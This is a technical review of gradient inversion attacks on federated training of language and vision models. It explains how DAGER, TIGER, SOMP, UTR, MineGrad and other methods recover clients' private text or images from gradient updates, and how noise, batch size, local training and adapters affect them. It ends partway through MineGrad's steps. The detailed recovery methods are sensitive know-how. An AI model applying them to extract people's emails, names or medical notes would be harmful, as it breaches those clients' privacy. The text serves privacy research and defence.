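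The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because the team ran them with the settings from their original papers, which had mainly tested BERT models. TAG's ROUGE-1 on single CoLA sentences was 78.9 on BERT but only 7.0 on GPT-2, so better tuning might have helped. But it probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since neither attack came close to exact recovery even on BERT.

DAGER was also faster on GPT-2. It took 3.5 hours to attack 100 batches of eight film-review sentences, or about two minutes per batch on one GPU. TAG took about 10 hours and LAMP more than 50. Gradient matching has to compute new gradients through the whole model thousands of times, which DAGER avoids.

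Length alone does not prevent recovery. The team cut legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights to 512 tokens and attacked them one at a time on GPT-2. DAGER scored 100 on both ROUGE measures, while LAMP scored 10.1 on ROUGE-1. A passage of that length could be a page of a contract or a patient's medical notes.

In most of these tests, the clients trained models to classify sentences, for example as positive or negative reviews. Classification gives an attacker less information than next-word prediction, because the loss depends on a single label. DAGER also scored above 99 when the clients trained GPT-2 to predict the next word. It missed only the last token of each sentence, which gets no input gradient.

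Some of the scores below 100 don't reflect failures of the attack. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, DAGER had a ROUGE-1 of 100 but a ROUGE-2 of 86 for single sentences recovered from GPT-2 gradients. Some of these texts were a single word, which contains no word pairs, so the scoring software gave them a ROUGE-2 of zero even when the attack had recovered them.

### Why encoders are harder

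An encoder such as BERT has no causal mask, so the vector for "owes" entering its second layer depends on "Ben" as well as "Anna". An attacker therefore can't confirm the opening "Anna owes" without knowing the rest of the sentence. If the attacker guesses a complete sentence and one word is wrong, the pass-or-fail check doesn't show which one.

The token check still works, because the vectors entering the first layer don't depend on the other tokens. But *DAGER* then has to test whole sentences, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Its developers used several shortcuts to reduce the search:

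- They located the tokens that mark the end of a sentence, which revealed the sentence lengths, and searched for the shortest sentences first. After recovering a sentence, they removed its tokens from the lists.
- At each position, they kept only as many candidates as there were sentences in the batch, choosing those closest to the span.
- If more than 10 million combinations remained, they tested a random sample of 10 million.

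With one sentence in the batch, each position has only one candidate token, which leaves nothing to search, so DAGER recovered single sentences from BERT perfectly. With eight sentences, each position has eight candidates, so a seven-token sentence has about 2 million possible combinations, and the attack can test them all. A 20-token sentence has about 10¹⁸, so a sample of 10 million covers roughly one in a hundred billion.

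DAGER's ROUGE-1 score on BERT with Rotten Tomatoes sentences fell from 100 at batch size 1 to 98.1 at 2, 66.8 at 4 and 37.1 at 8. DAGER recovered the shorter CoLA sentences better, scoring 67.8 at batch size 8. At that batch size, the search was also very slow on BERT, taking 195 hours for 100 batches of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, compared with 3.5 hours on GPT-2.

A score of 37.1 shouldn't reassure a client too much. It measures the sentences that DAGER assembled, but the attacker also has the lists from the token check. From these, the attacker could learn that a certain name or diagnosis was in the batch without ever finding the sentence it came from.

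DAGER's advantage over gradient matching is also much smaller on encoders. For CoLA batches of eight on BERT, Feng and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 71.0 and a ROUGE-2 of 43.6 for GRAB, compared with DAGER's 67.8 and 48.8. GRAB achieved this with dropout on and without knowing the labels or individual sentence lengths, though it did know the longest length. The two teams used different samples of sentences, so the comparison is rough, but neither attack seems clearly better at that batch size.

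*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026), a newer attack, avoids testing so many combinations. It still uses the span, but gradually minimises the distance from it. The attack starts from random embeddings, runs them through the first few layers, and adjusts them to bring the vectors at each layer closer to the span of that layer's gradient. This is a continuous search like gradient matching, but it has a different objective and doesn't need to compute gradients for the whole model.

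However, a guess can fit inside the span perfectly and still miss most of the batch, as eight copies of one correct sentence would miss the other seven. For encoders, Kalikman and colleagues therefore also penalise a guess if its vectors fail to cover the whole span. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a recent encoder, they reached a ROUGE-1 of about 60 with batches of up to 16 sequences, twice the largest batch size tried with DAGER on BERT. That is a serious leak, but still far from word-for-word recovery.

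### What exact recovery requires

DAGER requires the vocabulary, the model weights the client used to compute its gradient, and the query gradients from the first two attention layers. Under FedSGD, an honest-but-curious server has all of these if it sees each client's update separately.

*DAGER* works without the labels, the sentence lengths, a language-model prior or the gradient of the embedding table, so freezing that table doesn't stop it. The attack also works with more than one type of loss and activation function. On GPT-2, it still scored above 99 with a different loss and, in a separate test, with ReLU as the activation function.

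The gradients must also be precise. DAGER depends on separating distances near zero from slightly larger ones, and added noise can hide that difference. Kalikman and colleagues found that the kind of noise clients add for differential privacy reduced DAGER's recovery to almost nothing, although their own attack still recovered some text. Ordinary rounding is less of a problem. DAGER still scored above 99 with a Llama 3.1 model at 16-bit precision, which is common in practice.

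Dropout could also interfere. If it acts on the embeddings before the first attention layer, it randomly sets some of their entries to zero. The vectors in the client's gradient then no longer match the ones the attacker computes from the table, and the basic token check should fail. GRAB handles dropout by estimating what was disabled, but the published DAGER algorithm has no such step.

The last condition is that the number of tokens in the batch must be smaller than the model's hidden dimension. For the smallest GPT-2, one 512-token legal text meets this condition, but two together do not. Shrikanth and colleagues have since recovered exact sentences beyond this limit with a different method, so the limit is specific to DAGER's check and doesn't guarantee that larger batches are safe.

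## Does combining many sentences or clients in one update hide them?

Combining text in one update makes it harder to recover but doesn't reliably hide it. DAGER's basic check fails once the number of tokens in an update roughly reaches the model's hidden dimension. Two attacks published in 2026 reportedly recover text from larger updates, one of them word for word, although recovery still falls towards zero as the amount of text grows.

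### Why the span check stops working

Once a batch reaches the hidden-dimension limit of d linearly independent token vectors, the columns of the query gradient normally span the whole d-dimensional space, so the embeddings of words that are not in the batch also pass the span check.

The small example used earlier to explain the span check shows what happens. The embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) spanned a plane, and the wrong candidate (1, 1, 0) lay 1.22 away from it. Now add a third token with the embedding (0, 0, 1), and give the layer a third output so that the gradient can have rank three. The wrong candidate is a combination of the three real embeddings:

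$$(1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 1) - 3 \times (0, 0, 1)$$

Its distance from the span is now zero, so the check accepts it, as it would any other candidate.

DAGER can partly work around a full-rank gradient by discarding the 20 weakest directions and testing candidates against the rest. On the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, this raised ROUGE-1 from 0 to 30.3 for batches of 128 short CoLA sentences. It helped much less with the longer Rotten Tomatoes sentences, where ROUGE-1 was 98.0 for batches of 32, 2.8 for batches of 64 and 0 for batches of 128.

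The number of sentences alone is a poor guide to whether a batch is safe. On Llama 2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, DAGER scored 99.7 on batches of 128 Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

*DAGER* describes exact reconstruction beyond the limit as unachievable, which is true of the span check. But the span check uses the query gradients, which are only a small part of what a client sends. An attacker can also use the gradients of the embedding table, the output layer and the MLP layers, or compare the whole gradient with the gradients of guessed sentences.

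### SOMP: choosing the sentences that explain the update

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, take the last of these approaches. If the attacker has a long list of candidate sentences that includes the real ones, a small number of candidates should be enough to reproduce the observed gradient:

$$g \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i g_i, \qquad |S| = B$$

Here g is the observed gradient, g_i is the gradient that candidate i would produce, and α_i is its weight. The attacker has to find S, the set of B candidates that belong in the sum.

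SOMP first ranks every token in the vocabulary, mostly by how well its embedding fits the first layer's query gradient, and keeps 960 to 3,200 candidates, depending on the batch size. It measures this fit separately for each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. Beam search then assembles the candidates into sentences, guided by the second layer's gradient and the fluency of the text. Because the ranking combines several signals, a token can remain a candidate despite a poor fit, but the beam search still drops tokens that lie too far from the span at a given position.

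The final stage uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for finding a few components in a mixed signal. It picks the candidate whose gradient aligns most closely with the observed gradient, subtracts that candidate's estimated contribution, and looks for the candidate that best fits the remainder. After each choice, it re-estimates the weights of all the candidates chosen so far. Removing this stage reduced SOMP's performance more than removing any other component.

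Li and Li tested the attack under FedSGD with an honest-but-curious server as the attacker. The largest gains were on IMDB film reviews, which they cut off at 512 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1 and then ROUGE-2 scores for GPT-J-6B, a decoder with six billion weights.

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 / 94.3 | 99.5 / 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 98.3 / 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 94.4 / 89.3 |
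| 8 | 69.3 / 39.2 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

With 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER scored 31.6. These are probably ROUGE-2 scores. The paper labels them ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of tokens recovered in the right order, allowing gaps, but its ROUGE-L scores for four and eight reviews are identical to its ROUGE-2 scores. Li and Li report that SOMP recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews on both GPT-J-6B and the newer Qwen3-8B. The two attacks were much closer on short sentences. With eight CoLA sentences on GPT-2, for example, ROUGE-1 was 100 for SOMP and 99.6 for DAGER.

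It's hard to tell how far past the hidden-dimension limit these tests went, because the results are grouped by number of reviews, not tokens. On GPT-2, eight reviews averaging only 100 tokens would exceed the limit, yet DAGER still had a ROUGE-1 of 68.2 on batches of eight. In DAGER's original tests, its scores collapsed soon after passing the limit, so either many of these reviews were very short or this version of DAGER behaves differently. SOMP is clearly better at separating long texts, but these results are weaker evidence that it works past the limit.

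SOMP also cannot reject a candidate that is almost right. If the true sentence isn't among the candidates, a near copy may have a similar enough gradient to take its place. One review called a film important because it was "really, really bad!", and SOMP returned "really bad!!!". That mistake is harmless, but a similar one could change a dose or a date.

### TIGER: searching for vectors inside the span

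TIGER, the attack by Kalikman and colleagues, replaces the pass-or-fail test with a search that minimises distance from the span:

$$\ell = \sum_{l=1}^{15} \sum_i \left\| \bar{z}_i^{\,l} - P^l \bar{z}_i^{\,l} \right\|_2^2$$

z̄ is the vector that the attacker's guess for token i produces at layer l, rescaled to length one, and P projects it onto the span of that layer's query gradient. Without the rescaling, the search could reach a distance of zero by shrinking every vector to zero. Summing the distances over 15 layers combines many weak signals about the same token. Recovery improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off between 10 and 15.

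On a decoder, TIGER recovers one token at a time from left to right. For each token, it runs 500 searches of 3,000 steps, keeps the result with the smallest total distance, and converts it to the most similar embedding in the vocabulary. Each search starts from a random vector that resembles the embeddings usually found at that position in Wikipedia text. The first token of every sentence in the update is an equally good solution, so a penalty steers each new search away from first tokens already found.

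On an encoder, TIGER has to search for the whole batch at once, with a penalty for failing to cover the span. When Kalikman and colleagues removed that penalty in a test with four passages, ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4. None of their ten attacks without the penalty recovered four different passages, and in three attacks all four reconstructions were copies of the same passage.

With full-precision gradients and eight 16-token passages, TIGER had a ROUGE-1 of 92.2 on Gemma-3-4B, a recent decoder, compared with 85.8 for DAGER. On the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell from 90.8 for one 16-token passage to 60.3 for sixteen, close to the 64.5 for a single passage of the same total length (256 tokens). How many words leak therefore seems to depend more on the total number of tokens than on how the client divides them into passages. However, TIGER recovered word order better from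 the sixteen short passages (ROUGE-L 50.7) than from the long one (26.5).

TIGER is still limited by the model's hidden dimension, d. Its largest encoder test used only a third as many tokens as the hidden dimension of 768, and Kalikman and colleagues expect the signal to fade as the total number of tokens approaches d. Adding layers doesn't remove this limit, because the span in each layer fills up in the same way.

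TIGER's main advantage is that it works with imprecise gradients. With gradients stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, its ROUGE-1 on the decoder fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. DAGER's earlier success with a 16-bit Llama model therefore doesn't extend to every low-precision setting.

TIGER also assumes that the server knows how many passages are in the batch and how long each one is. The server may not need to know the exact batch size. In a related attack on images, Bouros and Liavas found that moderately overestimating it generally did no harm, though they scored only the best reconstructions and discarded the surplus.

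### Recovering other clients' sentences by subtraction

The clearest evidence of recovery beyond the limit comes from Shrikanth and colleagues, whose attacker is an ordinary client. In each round the client receives the model before and after the update. Dividing the difference by the learning rate gives the average gradient G of all c clients. The attacker knows its own gradient and can remove it:

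$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

What remains, R, is the average gradient of everyone else. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. List the tokens that the other clients used.
2. Assemble candidate sentences from those tokens.
3. Check each candidate against two separate parts of R.
4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences from R and start again, stopping when a pass confirms nothing new.

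**Listing the tokens** relies on the embedding table, whose non-zero gradient rows reveal the vocabulary of the text regardless of the hidden-dimension limit.

**Assembling candidates** relies on the output layer. When a token comes next in a training sentence, its output row receives a contribution that points along the model's final vector for the words before it. For example, if a training sentence begins "Anna still owes Ben", the row for "Ben" contains the vector for "Anna still owes". A decoder's vector for an opening doesn't depend on later words, so the attacker can compute the same vector and compare directions. Beam search combines this comparison with a small bonus for fluency. In the main experiment, the full attack recovered 100 sentences, compared with 48 without the fluency bonus and none without the output-layer comparison.

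**Checking candidates** requires something that most transformers don't provide. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, each block's MLP runs after its attention layer, so its input already depends on the surrounding words. In parallel-residual models such as Pythia and GPT-J, the attention layer and the MLP both read the block's input directly. These two models also add position information only inside attention, so the input to the first MLP depends on nothing but the token itself. The attacker can therefore compute a, the vector that enters the MLP's last weight matrix, for every token on the list. The gradient of that matrix is

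$$G_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_{t} d_t \, a_t^\top$$

where the sum runs over the distinct tokens t. The unknown d_t is the total derivative of the loss with respect to the first block's output at every position where t occurs. Since the attacker knows G_MLP and every a_t, it can solve for every d_t by least squares.

The hidden-dimension limit doesn't apply to this calculation. It has a unique solution as long as the vectors a_t are linearly independent, which is possible if there are no more distinct tokens than the MLP has dimensions. In Pythia-160M the MLP has 3,072 dimensions, four times d. Repeating a word doesn't count against this limit, but it mixes several contexts into one d_t.

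For each token in a candidate sentence, the attacker now has two observed quantities, the token's row in the embedding gradient and d_t. The attacker computes what the candidate alone would contribute to each. If the candidate was in the data and nobody else used that token, both observed quantities should be the same multiple of the computed ones. The attack accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens match, their factors agree, and one of the matching tokens is near the end. The last condition keeps the attack from accepting the opening of a longer sentence.

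Subtracting a recovered sentence's contribution helps because sentences share words. Suppose the update contains "Anna still owes Ben money" and "Carl owes Dana rent", with one token per word. The last word of each sentence can't be used as a check because it gets no input gradient. The row for "owes" combines both sentences, so it matches neither. The first sentence still has three matches, "Anna", "still" and "Ben", which are enough for the attack to accept it. The second has only "Carl" and "Dana", so it fails. After the attacker subtracts the first sentence's contribution, the row for "owes" contains only the second's, which gives the second sentence its third match.

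The main experiment used Pythia-160M and film reviews from SST-2. Four clients besides the attacker contributed 32 sentences each, with up to 16 tokens per sentence, for a total of up to 2,048 tokens, or 2.7 times the hidden dimension of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49. All 100 accepted sentences were correct. With the same numbers of clients and tokens, the attack recovered 123 of 128 texts from the Enron emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers. The recovered emails included names, phone numbers and a home address.

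### How far these results extend

Shrikanth and colleagues claim exact recovery with 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepts is correct. In their tests, this held for short film reviews but not for longer text. In a separate test, four clients contributed eight Enron texts each. The attack recovered all 32 when they were capped at 16 to 48 tokens, but precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96. The 64-token test contained 2,048 tokens, the same total as the main experiment, so longer texts seem to cause false matches even when the total amount of text doesn't change.

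The 16-token cap also means that an exactly recovered "sentence" may be only part of a longer text. Many of the recovered emails are just the opening words of a message. These words can still be sensitive, but they are easier to recover than a whole letter or medical record.

Recovery also falls as the total number of tokens grows. The attack recovered only 42 of 512 film-review sentences when each had 16 tokens, for a total of 8,192. Adding clients and enlarging batches had similar effects. With 512 eight-token sentences, recovery was 43.2% when 64 clients sent 8 each and 40.8% when four clients sent 128 each. In the largest tests, which had up to 65,536 tokens, recovery approached zero. Four clients would reach that total if each sent 32 texts of 512 tokens, so an ordinary fine-tuning round on long documents could be beyond this attack.

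Part of the decline comes from the method itself. More text contains more distinct tokens, which makes d_t harder to calculate. It also contains more shared words, which leaves fewer tokens that can confirm a sentence. If the first pass confirms no sentence, the attack has nothing to subtract and stops.

The dependence on parallel-residual models is a bigger restriction, since many widely used models have a different design. For those, Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version of the attack without the MLP evidence. Across all the GPT-2 tests, it accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct. It recovered only one to three of the 128 sentences in the main experiment, depending on the dataset. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences from an update with only 256 tokens, far below that model's hidden dimension of 4,096. Some sentences can therefore leak from GPT-2 even beyond the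 limit, but the high recovery rates apply only to Pythia and GPT-J.

How much the attack recovers also depends on how the server applies the update. Weighting clients by the size of their data made almost no difference, and the attack still recovered 101 sentences. It recovered none when the server used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient. In the first round, Adam reduces the update to little more than the sign of each entry. The researchers warn that an attack designed for Adam might still work.

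### Why the older attacks scored zero

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in any setting, even below the hidden-dimension limit. This seems to contradict DAGER's original ROUGE scores of nearly 100.

Most of the contradiction probably comes from the last token of each sentence, which DAGER can't recover when clients train on next-token prediction, as they did here. In an eight-token sentence, DAGER could recover the first seven tokens and still not score an exact match. The missing token hardly lowered the ROUGE scores in *DAGER*, and Kalikman and colleagues exclude it from their decoder scores. The new attack can find it because the output layer's gradient also shows which tokens appeared only as the final token.

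The setup put DAGER at a further disadvantage. The main runs left out its remedy for full-rank gradients, although the researchers say a separate test of that remedy on some of the failed cases produced no candidates. They also stopped each search after 10 million extensions, scored any run that reached this cap as zero, and discarded its unfinished sentences. DAGER is more likely to reach the cap on Pythia and GPT-J than on GPT-2, because the first-layer check doesn't reveal token positions in those models, which leaves many more combinations to try.

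The other two comparisons also have problems. FILM works better when the model has begun to memorise the client's text, but the researchers ran it on pretrained models not fine-tuned on the private data. They had no original code for SOMP, so they rebuilt it from its paper.

The older attacks could therefore still do harm below the limit, despite their exact-match scores of zero. A client whose sentences leak except for the final word loses nearly as much privacy as one whose sentences leak completely. The new attack also had higher partial-overlap scores in almost every setting, so it is probably stronger on these models, but by less than the exact-match scores suggest.

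### Do several local training steps hide the data?

FedAvg mixes the gradients of several local steps into one weight change, but this turns out to be a weak defence against the span check. Each step changes the query matrix by a product of token vectors and errors. If the token vectors stay the same, the products add up to another product of the same kind:

$$W_{\text{start}} - W_{\text{end}} = \eta \sum_t X^\top E_t = X^\top \Big( \eta \sum_t E_t \Big)$$

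Here η is the learning rate and E_t contains the errors at step t. The total change therefore normally has the same span as a single gradient. *DAGER* treats the vectors entering the first attention layer as fixed, which is strictly true only if the client doesn't train the embeddings or the normalisation before that layer. The vectors entering the second layer do change as the first block learns, so the attack should work less well as the weights change more.

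Its experiments on GPT-2 fit this explanation. Each client trained on 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, divided into mini-batches.

| Passes over the data | Learning rate | Mini-batch size | DAGER's ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 4 | 98.4 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 4 | 95.4 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 4 | 96.0 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 16 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 4 | 84.2 |

ROUGE-1 was still 95.4 after ten passes in mini-batches of four, or 40 training steps. Raising the learning rate fivefold reduced it to 84.2, a larger effect than doubling the number of passes. Li and Li ran similar tests with SOMP and got nearly the same scores, including 95.3 after ten passes, but they didn't try the highest learning rate.

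These clients had only 16 sentences, well below the hidden-dimension limit. Training on the same sentences again adds hardly any new token vectors, while training on additional sentences adds more. A client that trains on 600 sentences of 20 tokens puts 12,000 tokens into its update, even if each mini-batch is small. FedAvg therefore protects a client against the span check mainly by combining more text in one update, and much less by adding training steps.

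Shrikanth and colleagues report that local training did not affect their attack, which had the same recovery in 20 combinations of step count and learning rate. This is surprising because their check compares gradients computed at the starting weights and allows only small errors, so the attack should miss at least a few sentences once the weights move. Their description of the attack also uses "FedAvg" for an average of single gradients, which was originally called FedSGD. Their result may mean that the weights barely moved in these tests. The result is weaker evidence about realistic local training than DAGER's results, which show the expected decline in recovery.

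## Does training only a small adapter hide the data?

A small adapter hides much of the data from a server that only observes, especially when the text has more tokens than the adapter's rank. It gives much less protection when the server can choose which parts of the model clients train, and almost none when the server supplies altered weights.

Clients usually freeze the original model and train a small number of added weights, called an adapter. They do this mainly because training billions of weights takes a lot of memory and sending an update of that size every round takes a lot of bandwidth. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) puts two thin matrices, A and B, beside a frozen weight matrix. A bottleneck adapter is a small network inserted between existing layers. It compresses each vector to fewer dimensions, applies an activation function and expands the result again.

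A query matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. At rank 16, A and B together have about 131,000 entries, which is less than 1% as many.

The server then receives gradients only for the added weights, plus those of a new classification layer if there is one. It gets no gradient for the embedding table, so it can't identify the words from that gradient's non-zero rows. It also doesn't get the position gradient that APRIL used on images or the query gradient that DAGER used on text.

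### What the LoRA gradients contain

With LoRA, a layer computes Y = X(W₀ + AB). The n rows of X are the token vectors, W₀ is frozen, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. If E again contains the output errors, the two gradients are:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = X^\top E\,B^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = A^\top X^\top E$$

XᵀE is the gradient that the server would see under full fine-tuning. LoRA reveals it only after multiplication by Bᵀ or Aᵀ.

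The gradient of A has r columns, each a combination of the token vectors. If there are fewer than r tokens and EBᵀ has full rank, these columns span the same space as the token vectors, so the span check still works. The limit on the number of tokens drops from d to r.

When a batch has more than r tokens, the LoRA gradient shows only an r-dimensional subspace of the tokens' span, so even the real tokens usually fail the check. In full fine-tuning, by contrast, too many tokens make every candidate pass.

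In the earlier two-token example, the real embeddings were (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the full gradient had the columns (1, 3, 5) and (2, −1, 3). With rank 1 and B = (1, 1), the gradient of A is the sum of those columns, (3, 2, 8). The attacker now has only the line spanned by this vector, instead of the plane spanned by the two columns. The real embeddings lie 0.56 and 0.84 away from the line, and the wrong candidate (1, 1, 0) lies 1.29 away. Testing whether each embedding lies exactly on the line would reject all three, but ranking them by distance would still put the real ones first here.

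Initialisation adds some protection at the start. LoRA normally begins with B set to zero, so AB is zero and the model behaves like the pretrained one. That also makes XᵀEBᵀ zero, so the first gradient of A reveals nothing. The gradient of B isn't zero, because A starts with random values. Its columns are combinations of token vectors that A has compressed to r numbers each. The server knows A, so in principle it could compress every candidate in the same way and run a span check on the compressed vectors, again provided there are fewer than r tokens. After the first update, B is no longer zero and the gradient of A starts to leak information, although *DAGER* notes that the rank of this gradient stays reduced for the first few steps.

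### A server that only observes

DAGER can attack LoRA with little change, by running the span check on the gradient of A instead of the query gradient. To get past the early training steps, its developers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Rotten Tomatoes sentences for three epochs, in batches of four. At rank 256, the attack then scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacked batches held 4 or 16 sentences. Four seems more likely, because 16 of these sentences would probably exceed 256 tokens.

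Rank 256 also makes the attack easier. *DAGER* calls it standard for Llama 2, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, put the usual range at 1 to 64. They ran DAGER on 16-token questions from Yahoo Answers, and recovery dropped sharply once the rank was below 16. At rank 8, then, even one short sentence is too long for DAGER to recover reliably.

Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FEDSPY-LLM*, try to get around this by replacing the exact test with a gradual search. Their attack, FedSpy-LLM, adjusts a guessed embedding x to minimise

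$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \gamma \left\| QQ^\top x - x \right\|_2 + \eta \left\| P_N\, x \right\|_2^2$$

The first term measures the mismatch with the observed gradient by comparing directions layer by layer, with more weight on layers with large gradients. The second is the distance between x and the span of the first attention layer's query gradient, where QQᵀ projects onto that span. Meerza and colleagues add the third term for adapters. P_N projects onto the directions missing from the gradient (its null space), so this term penalises any part of the guess that lies in those directions. γ and η set the strength of the penalties.

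Both penalties push the guess into the subspace that the server can see, which is correct only if there are fewer than r tokens. At low rank there may be more, and the real embeddings then lie partly outside that subspace, so the penalties favour a wrong answer. The paper extends its theorem about token vectors and gradient columns to adapters without adding this condition. The search may still succeed, because the mismatch term also uses the adapters in later layers, but the subspace argument doesn't explain why it would.

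FedSpy-LLM then puts the recovered tokens in order. It tries each token in the first position, computes the gradient of that partial sentence, and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the observed one. It repeats this for each later position. This is meant to distinguish sentences such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", which have the same words and are equally fluent. For a classification task, Meerza and colleagues say the attacker must first convert the task to next-word prediction. It's not clear how a server that only observes could do this, since the client's gradient would still come from classification.

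The attack was tested on language models of several sizes with SLoRA and FedAdapter, which are versions of LoRA and bottleneck adapters designed for federated learning. It reportedly outperformed seven earlier attacks consistently. For adapters, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of those attacks were built for full gradients, and adapter gradients give them little information. The server in these tests alters nothing, but it must see each client's update separately.

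### A server that chooses what clients train

In federated learning, the server usually chooses the model and which parts of it clients train. This choice can make the gradients more revealing, even if the server makes it openly and doesn't tamper with any weights.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* how much one adapter's location can matter. Their attack, UTR, needs a bottleneck adapter directly after the embedding layer. MAD-X, a framework for adapting models to new languages and tasks, already uses this design, and Hugging Face includes it in its adapter library.

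The embedding table is frozen, so the input to this adapter is a fixed function of the token. The server can look up every vocabulary token in the table and use the adapter's gradient to test whether it was in the batch. The server thus recovers the unordered word list that freezing the table was supposed to hide. UTR then assembles sentences from the list with a greedy search. It drops combinations that break rules of grammar or meaning and tests the rest against the gradients of adapters in later layers.

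Chen and colleagues report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores above 99 on GPT-2 Large, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B, with batches of up to 128 sentences. UTR beat LAMP and DAGER by at least 26 points on small batches and 90 on large ones.

These scores depend on the width of the adapters. Chen and colleagues say the number of words UTR can recover depends on the dimension of the space the adapter's gradient spans. Reducing a hidden dimension of 1,280 sixteenfold leaves a bottleneck of 80 dimensions, which is far too narrow for 128 sentences, so the results on large batches presumably come from much wider adapters. The results also don't carry over to LoRA, since the researchers say the attack doesn't directly apply to other ways of training a small part of a model.

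Badiya and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for images by applying LoRA to ViT-Small, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Rank-128 LoRA reduces the number of gradient entries from about 21 million to 3.5 million, which is still far more than the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. But with the position embeddings frozen, the attacks had the problems of near-identical gradients and jumbled patches described earlier.

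Badiya and colleagues solve this by having the server add trainable position embeddings to every layer of the model. Standard vision transformers don't have these. They call the server honest-but-curious because it announces the design and doesn't interfere with the clients' training. They also show that clients would have no obvious reason to object, because accuracy didn't fall. On CIFAR-10 it was 97.8% with the extra embeddings and 97.7% without, and on a dataset of car photographs it rose from 84.4% to 85.0%. But this server does more than observe, because it adds the component that the attack depends on.

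### What a pretrained generator contributes

The attack itself builds on GIAS, which, like GGL, searches the inputs of a pretrained image generator, G. It looks for the input z, a short list of numbers called a latent code, whose image would produce the observed gradient g:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z}\; D\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(G(z)), y),\, g\big) + R(z)$$

Here f is the model under attack, y is the label, which the attacker knows, and R keeps the code close to those the generator normally receives. Once the code is good enough, GIAS also adjusts the generator's weights, which lets it recover details that the original generator could not produce from any code.

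The table shows how three attacks performed on single CIFAR-10 images, each with and without the extra position embeddings. Only GIAS uses a generator.

| Attack | PSNR / SSIM, standard model | PSNR / SSIM, extra position embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| APRIL | 12.8 / 0.40 | 12.0 / 0.45 |
| GradViT | 15.0 / 0.40 | 16.6 / 0.48 |
| GIAS | 15.8 / 0.34 | 25.9 / 0.79 |

On the standard model, the generator hardly helped. GIAS's images had a slightly higher PSNR than GradViT's but a lower SSIM, and they often had patches in the wrong places. The position gradients also helped little without a generator. Using both raised PSNR by ten decibels, probably because the generator rules out unnatural-looking images and the position gradients rule out natural-looking ones with the wrong layout.

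This combination also worked when the generator's training data differed somewhat from the client's. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the attack reached an SSIM of 0.79 on CIFAR-100. With a generator trained on one collection of car photographs, it reached 0.72 on another, compared with 0.07 without the position gradients. The generator was the same with and without those gradients, so the difference is good evidence that the private details came from the gradient.

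The face results are harder to interpret. The attack's SSIM on these faces was 0.59, but the private photographs came from CelebA and the generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a processed selection of CelebA photographs. Even if the generator's training data included none of the private images, it probably included other pictures of the same celebrities.

A lower rank didn't stop the attack. At rank 16, the position embeddings still added 10.7 decibels to GIAS, about the same as at rank 128. The position gradients don't pass through the LoRA matrices, so their size doesn't depend on the rank.

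Larger batches protected the images much better. The attack's SSIM fell from 0.79 for one image to 0.63 for four, 0.24 for sixteen and 0.11 for thirty-two. Combining four clients with one image each through secure aggregation gave an SSIM of 0.59, close to the result for a batch of four. When each client held sixteen images and took several local training steps, as in FedAvg, SSIM was between 0.22 and 0.24.

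Initialisation also affected the results. The main results come from starting both LoRA matrices with random values, which is unusual. With B starting at zero, PSNR fell from 25.9 to 23.5. The drop is small given that the gradient of A is then zero, which again suggests that the position gradients carry most of the useful information. A third scheme, LoRA-One, reduced PSNR to 10.3 with or without the position embeddings. Badiya and colleagues don't explain why, so it is too early to treat LoRA-One as a defence.

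### A server that rewrites the frozen weights

MineGrad, the attack by Sami and colleagues, assumes a malicious server. Clients normally download the frozen model from the server, which gives it a chance to replace the weights before training begins. MineGrad uses this to turn the model into a device for copying tokens into the LoRA gradients:

1. The server replaces the position vectors. Each position gets its own pair of coordinates with values of about 100 and −100, while the entries of word embeddings typically lie between −1 and 1.
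2. It sets the attention weights so that each token attends only to itself, and sets the rest of each block to pass the vectors on unchanged. The tokens therefore reach the deeper layers without mixing.
3. It sets A to zero and gives B values that link each column of A to one position. This reverses the usual initialisation. AB is still zero, but now the gradient of A isn't.
4. It makes the last block average all the tokens, and makes the classification layer predict one class with near certainty, so that it knows the size of the error in advance.

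The gradient for column k of A is then approximately proportional to

$$\sum_i u_i v_i\, x_i$$

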